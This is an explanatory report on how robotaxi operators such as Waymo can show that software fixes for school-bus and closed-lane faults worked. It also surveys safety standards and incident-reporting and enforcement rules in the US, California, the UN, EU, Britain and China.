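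Operators should track a repair by counting encounters with the hazard, such as stopped school buses or closed lanes, rather than calendar months, because the cars may meet the hazard more often in some months than in others. There are few school buses in July, and a car barred from freeways cannot enter a freeway construction zone. Suppose the cars used to illegally pass one in every 2,000 stopped school buses they encountered. By the rule of three, the operator would need 6,000 encounters in a row without a mistake to show any improvement with 95% confidence, and 60,000 to show a 90% reduction.

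Waymo's claim of no citations since March is fairly strong evidence by this standard. It covers nearly five months of school, excluding the summer holidays. Austin alone had four violations between December 11 and January 12. At that rate, about 19 more would be expected, and the chance of none would be negligible. The cars are very probably passing fewer buses than they did last winter. But a citation requires a bus with a camera, a contractor who selects the video and a police officer who agrees that it shows an offence, so some incidents never lead to one. The improvement also seems to have come well after the November 2025 update, and Waymo did not identify the change responsible in its short statement.

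The assumption of independence doesn't hold for the freeway entries. The thirteen entries in the spring happened on three dates, probably because several cars met the same closure. They are therefore much weaker evidence about how often the software goes wrong than thirteen separate failures would be, and a month without entries afterward is less surprising.

The entries listed in the second recall begin on October 1, 98 days after the cars started to return to freeways, and there were 11 within 40 days. If there were none in between, an operator looking at the figures in late September could reasonably have thought the repair had worked, because at the spring rate of three bad days in 38, the chance of 98 days without one is only about 1 in 2,000.

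The June software may have handled the closures the cars met in summer but not those they met in autumn. Waymo also expanded its California service area in August and opened freeway trips in Austin in September, which would have exposed the cars to new roadworks. A later software release could also have weakened the repair. A period without incidents is evidence about the roads and software of that period, so an operator has to keep monitoring after either changes.

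Engineers can get some evidence sooner by running the new software on recorded encounters. They can test it overnight on thousands of encounters with stopped buses, including many that the old software handled correctly. They can also run it in cars without letting it drive, and record when it would have moved. Neither method fully replaces evidence from service, because the traffic cannot react to what the new software would have done.

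### Why a repair may miss the fault or cause another

Retraining can fail because the important examples are rare. Suppose a model learns from 20 million video clips and 2,000 of them show a stopped school bus. If the model gets all of those clips wrong, its average error rises by only 1 in 10,000, so training does little to correct the mistake. Engineers can repeat the bus clips 100 times, which raises their share to about 1%. The model may then learn the details of those particular buses, or start stopping for parked buses whose lights are off.

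A change can also affect behaviour that engineers did not mean to change, because a neural network uses many of the same parameters for different tasks. Koopman speculates that this kind of repair is more difficult with end-to-end learning, because it can be hard to work out which training data will remove an unwanted behaviour. Koopman may be right about newer systems, but this does not easily explain the first school-bus fault. Waymo described a separate method for predicting other vehicles' movements and a feature that used those predictions, and its engineers found the cause of the fault within weeks.

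Repairs to ordinary rules also have side effects. One repair after the hand-signal crash would be to make the car keep following an officer's instruction when the officer is out of sight, but the car could then wait indefinitely if the officer has left. The software needs a rule for when an instruction expires, and engineers have to test that rule at junctions where the officer is hidden, has walked away or has handed over to a colleague.

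The risk grows with the number of changes in a release. If each of 20 changes has a 1% chance of causing a serious new fault, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. A hotfix with a single change is safer and makes any new problem easier to trace. Waymo's school-bus hotfix went out with other changes to the cars' behaviour around buses, which may have helped the cars but made it harder to tell what the hotfix itself achieved.

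Engineers can tune a repair too closely to the events that prompted it, just as they can to a fixed set of simulated test scenes. To guard against this, they can hold back some of the recorded events while designing the repair, then test it on them. The construction-zone entries in the spring fell on only three dates, so there was little to hold back.

Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo made the same misjudgment with school buses, floods and construction zones. Each time, the company applied a quick fix, kept operating and then had more incidents. Koopman wrote this in June, referring to the April fix for construction zones. The autumn entries strengthen the criticism because they followed a full software remedy that Waymo had taken weeks to prepare.

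Koopman also thinks Waymo should have begun an urgent review and stopped the affected service after the first Phoenix entry on April 11. An operator whose cars drive millions of miles a week cannot shut down after every strange event, but this one involved driving at speed into a place where people work on foot, and the cars could have used surface streets for a few days. If Waymo had taken them off Phoenix's freeways that week, the five entries on April 19 would not have happened.

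### The operator's case for finding faults in service

Waymo called the two recalls in November "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. In June, it emphasised that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and told regulators before filing the recall, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

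Since testing misses some rare faults, an operator has to find them in service, preferably before anyone gets hurt. Waymo found the first known event from the August release through its own monitoring rather than through a crash or a citation. It then updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, which is faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers and be sure they had all learned the lesson.

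An earlier case ended better for Waymo. Between 2022 and 2024, its cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with gates, chains and similar barriers. The company was already working on new software when NHTSA began investigating in May 2024, and it had updated the affected cars by the end of that year. It filed a recall for 1,212 vehicles several months later. According to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, NHTSA reviewed 367 reports, including 109 crashes of various kinds, and closed the investigation without further action, though the closure does not prove that the repair worked.

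The argument that monitoring works is weaker when the same mistake comes back. A first entry into a construction zone may support it, but another in November, after two repairs and a recall, shows that the earlier checks were not good enough. Outsiders also found some of the problems. Atlanta's schools had reports from May 2025, and a news story prompted NHTSA's first school-bus investigation.

The absence of injuries is also less reassuring than it sounds. Waymo says none of the 11 closed-lane entries in the autumn caused a collision. But even if each entry had a 20% chance of causing one, there would be a 9% chance of no collisions in all 11.

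Waymo could make its repairs much easier to judge by publishing a few more numbers. For school buses, it could report each month how many stopped buses its cars met and how many they passed, by software version. Waymo is better placed to count these encounters than a school district with cameras on its buses, because it owns every car and holds the logs.

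## What rules require once a system is in service

Regulators require operators to report crashes and safety defects, and some can restrict a service immediately. But crash reports leave out dangerous mistakes that hurt nobody, such as driving into a closed lane. Waymo has no legal duty to publish how many stopped school buses its cars meet. Under engineering standards, developers should also plan for hazards that nobody has met yet, but following these standards is usually voluntary.

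### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which means avoiding harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. It applies when a model mistakes a fire hose for debris, for example, whereas a broken brake sensor falls under ISO 26262. *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) covers the safety of the intended functionality from development through operation.

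The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas. The examples here are illustrative.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A dry street in daylight | A strange scene that the car would handle well |
| Hazardous | A flooded lane on a fast road | A scene that would cause a dangerous mistake, but that nobody has tested |

Developers shrink the known hazardous area by changing the design or narrowing the ODD. To shrink the unknown hazardous area, they search for hazards with varied simulations, expert analysis and long drives in different places. Each hazard they find becomes a known one that they can fix.

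Nobody can measure the unknown area directly, so a developer sets a tolerable rate of harm and calculates the rate of mistakes that would cause it. Suppose the developer will accept one serious injury per 100 million miles from needless hard braking. Suppose also that another vehicle is following closely in 1 case in 10, that it hits the car in 1 in 20 of those cases, and that 1 in 50 of those crashes causes a serious injury. That gives one injury per 10,000 needless stops, so the car can brake needlessly at most once every 10,000 miles. By the rule of three, 30,000 miles without a needless stop would support the claim that the car meets this limit with 95% confidence, whereas testing the injury rate directly would take 300 million miles without a serious injury.

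The saving depends on three estimated fractions, and the method works only for mistakes that someone has already identified. For mistakes not yet identified, the developer can show that new kinds of hazard are appearing less and less often, as in the Good–Turing calculation, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO 21448 therefore also requires monitoring after release. The company has to look for hazards it missed and for changes in roads or traffic that undermine its assumptions. In the braking example, it should count needless stops and check whether other drivers follow closely in only 1 case in 10.

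### Safety cases that service data can disprove

UL 4600, an American standard from 2020 that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists what the case must cover but sets no pass mark.

It also requires safety performance indicators, which attach a measurable limit to a claim in the case. Suppose an operator claims that its cars enter closed lanes no more than once in 50 million miles. A fleet driving 17 million miles a month should have at most about one entry every three months. Six entries in a month, as Waymo had in Phoenix in April, would show the claim was wrong even though nobody was hurt. The operator would have to repair the cars, restrict them or withdraw the claim.

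ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to write safety requirements for the model and its training data, including which situations the data must contain. They must also justify the trained model's safety and keep checking it in service. ISO/TS 5083, also recent, extends the safety case into service. In the version that *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes, the company updates the case after incidents and corrective actions.

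### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* requires the manufacturers and operators on its service list to report crashes that meet certain criteria within five calendar days of learning about them, and to report other crashes of driverless cars monthly. Until June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

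Four extra days make little difference to an investigation that takes months, but they could matter if the cars are still making the same mistake. The reporting period starts only when the company learns of the crash. Tesla reported the fatal crash in NHTSA's poor-visibility investigation seven months after it happened.

Defect law has a similar weakness, because the reporting deadline starts only when a company determines that a safety defect exists. The company then has five working days to notify NHTSA. Waymo reported its first closed-lane recall well within that limit, but 62 days after a vehicle first entered a closed lane in Phoenix.

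NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation and go to court to enforce it. It does not issue operating permits for robotaxi services, so the power to take one off the road quickly lies mainly with the states.

### California's rules of April 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need in the state. Under its 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it had acted against two companies, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It acted against one of them, Pony.ai, after a test car crashed in October 2021. A diagnostic check in the car had apparently mistaken a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down with no fallback to keep the car under control, and the car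 hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

The other company was Cruise. When its cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet because the agency's only formal option was a full suspension.

California's DMV can now limit a fleet's size, its speed, and where and in what weather it drives, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It can also limit operating hours or require a person on board. Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it normally gives 30 days' notice but can act at once against an imminent hazard, as it did when it banned Waymo from freeways. The company can then get a hearing within 21 days of requesting one, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company must submit data showing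 how it has dealt with the problem.

The DMV may also immediately suspend cars that are under an open federal recall for their driving software. Waymo has not finished its latest remedy for closed lanes, so the DMV arguably has grounds to suspend every recalled car in the state. The DMV has restricted only freeway driving, which is more proportionate. Still, the risk of suspension gives companies a reason to delay filing recalls.

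Since July 1, police have been able to give a company a notice of noncompliance when its car appears to break a traffic law. After a traffic stop, the DMV depends on the company to forward the notice, which it must do within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no set penalty. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that the important thing is what happens next.

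For emergencies, the company must:

- answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, using staff who know the car's situation;
- be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs;
- tell its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's electronic message.

The 30-second limit addresses the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout, but it does not apply to the cars' requests for help. The two-minute limit covers only sending the instruction, so cars stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave.

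Remote assistants need training and a driving licence, which can be from another country. They must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews. These requirements would not have prevented the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, since a trained, licensed assistant can still misread a video.

Companies must also report every quarter how many miles their cars drove and how often a car became immobilised. A car counts as immobilised if it stops in an active lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves or drives it. The reports would have left out about 96% of the long stops during the blackout, because nobody had to retrieve those cars.

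The DMV can fill some of these gaps by demanding information. After a credible report of an incident, it can ask the company to identify every similar incident and give the software version each car was running. Outsiders lacked this information when they tried to judge Waymo's fix for how its cars behave around school buses.

### The UN and European rules

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. They require an audited safety management system, continuous monitoring and a recorder for safety data (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two versions, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The other is for countries such as the United States, which can decline to adopt it if they give their reasons (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*,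 2026).

Regulation No. 185 should come into force in late January 2027 at the earliest, because a notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from the end of July 2026 to object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month.

The rules rely more on the company's safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This suits unfamiliar hazards, because nobody can put an unknown scene into a fixed test. Officials must therefore be able to find flaws in an argument written by the company's experts.

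In-service monitoring should give an early sign that cars are behaving differently from the system that passed approval (*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, 2025). Companies will have to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. These could include driving into a closed lane, even without a crash. Much will depend on the official guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs expects to go to a vote in March.

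The European Union has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Manufacturers must notify authorities of safety-critical occurrences without delay, report within a month on problems they need to fix, and send a summary every year. A car that has stopped in a minimal risk condition may move again only after its own checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause has gone, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026). This requirement might not have prevented the Cruise dragging, because the car's own checks could have missed the woman underneath and cleared it to move.

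### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Companies will have to share safety information, and withholding it or giving false information can be a crime. Ministers can suspend a vehicle's authorisation. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent harm, without assigning blame. The government still has to set many details in regulations, including reporting deadlines, and has been aiming to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

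China combines national rules with city permits. National rules for road tests from 2021 require a company to report within 24 hours any crash that kills or seriously injures someone. Transport ministry guidelines from 2023 require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. That minimum is roughly 14 times as many people per car as Waymo had on duty in February.

More staff would have helped in the San Francisco blackout, but much less in Wuhan if the cars there did lose their connection. The Wuhan stoppage also shows the limits of reporting only to officials, since Baidu resumed some service without publishing the cause.

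| Rules | Who reports, and what | How fast | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Manufacturers and operators: crashes and defects | Five days for specified crashes, monthly for others; five working days for defects | NHTSA can order a recall |
| California | Permit holders: crashes, defects, police notices, immobilised cars | Federal deadlines for crashes; same day as NHTSA for defects; 24 or 72 hours for notices; quarterly for immobilised cars | DMV, immediately if necessary |
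| UN Regulation No. 185, not yet in force | Manufacturers: critical and significant occurrences | Short-term and periodic reports | National approval authorities |
| EU | Manufacturers: safety-critical occurrences and fleet data | Without delay, within a month, and yearly | Approval authorities |
| Britain, not yet fully in force | Authorised companies and licensed operators: safety information | Regulations will set this | Ministers |
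| China, road tests | Companies: serious crashes | 24 hours | City and national authorities |

### How aviation and shipping differ

Aviation authorities collect reports of events that caused no damage. In the EU, pilots, controllers and engineers must report listed events, such as a near-collision or an aircraft entering a runway without permission, within 72 hours. Their employer then has 72 hours to inform the authority. The law generally protects people who report honest mistakes, which makes them more willing to report them.

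Separate bodies investigate accidents and serious incidents to prevent future ones, without deciding who is liable. The NTSB does this in the United States and also investigates a few road cases, but it can only recommend changes. Its inquiry into the Austin school bus case found that the remote assistant had given a wrong answer, an error that the reporting rules had not brought to light because there was no crash to report.

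The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is more cautious about machine learning than road regulators are. Its guidance so far covers systems that assist a human or work alongside one, and leaves more independent systems for later. Developers must define the conditions in which a model may operate, show that the training data cover them, and monitor whether inputs stay within them. EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules in November 2025. The camera-based landing systems described earlier would have to meet requirements like these before airlines could rely on them.

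Under the IMO's voluntary code for shipping, the owner should define the ship's operating limits and a fallback for when the ship leaves them. The country where the ship is registered decides whether to approve it and must investigate the most serious accidents. The IMO plans to learn from the first ships before it makes the code binding. That is reasonable while there are so few ships, provided that owners report near misses as well as groundings.

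### Proof before expansion

San Francisco's mayor wants companies to prove that their cars can handle large incidents. In the July letter to the state, the mayor argued that California's rules do not deal adequately with major events, according to ABC7. The timing supports this argument, because the state's emergency provisions were already in effect when the traffic jam happened on July 4. The Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* records them taking effect on July 1. The provisions require companies to answer a fire officer's call quickly, but not to show that they can clear hundreds of cars from a crowded district.

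The mileage requirements do not test this either. A new applicant for a robotaxi permit must first drive 50,000 test miles, which Waymo's fleet covers in about two hours. By the rule of three, driving that far without a dangerous mistake would show only that such mistakes happen less than about once every 17,000 miles. City-wide emergencies are far too rare to turn up in so few miles.

Operators answer that strict rules keep cars that drive more safely than people off the road. Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. If a fleet five times as large prevented five times as many, keeping the fleet at its present size for a month would result in about 15 more such crashes. This is an upper estimate, because many of the extra miles would be driven without a passenger and so wouldn't replace human driving, but it is a good reason to avoid long delays.

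Targeted restrictions greatly weaken the operators' objection. After the freeway ban, Waymo told CBS News that it was still providing over half a million trips a week on surface streets. Rules may also help the industry grow. The California State Assembly cites a 2026 poll by a road safety campaign group in which 61% of respondents said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns.

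Regulators have used crash reports to find faults that cause crashes. NHTSA used them to identify the pattern in Tesla's poor-visibility crashes and to examine Waymo's collisions with gates. Crash reports have been much less useful for finding mistakes that don't lead to a crash. A news story prompted the first school-bus investigation, and until the DMV changed its rules, it learned of immobilised cars only through social media and news reports. Critics therefore have the stronger case on reporting, and requiring operators to report near misses, as in aviation, would not delay any operator's expansion.

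A drill to prove an operator's readiness need not take long. The operator could simulate a thousand simultaneous requests for help from its cars, have city dispatchers flood its hotline with calls, and actually order its cars out of a district on a quiet night. Smith told ABC7 that keeping robotaxis away from big events could work in the short term, but that a night-shift janitor or an emergency room technician still has to get across the city. Requiring the drill before an operator adds cars, while letting its existing cars keep running, would avoid leaving those passengers without a ride.
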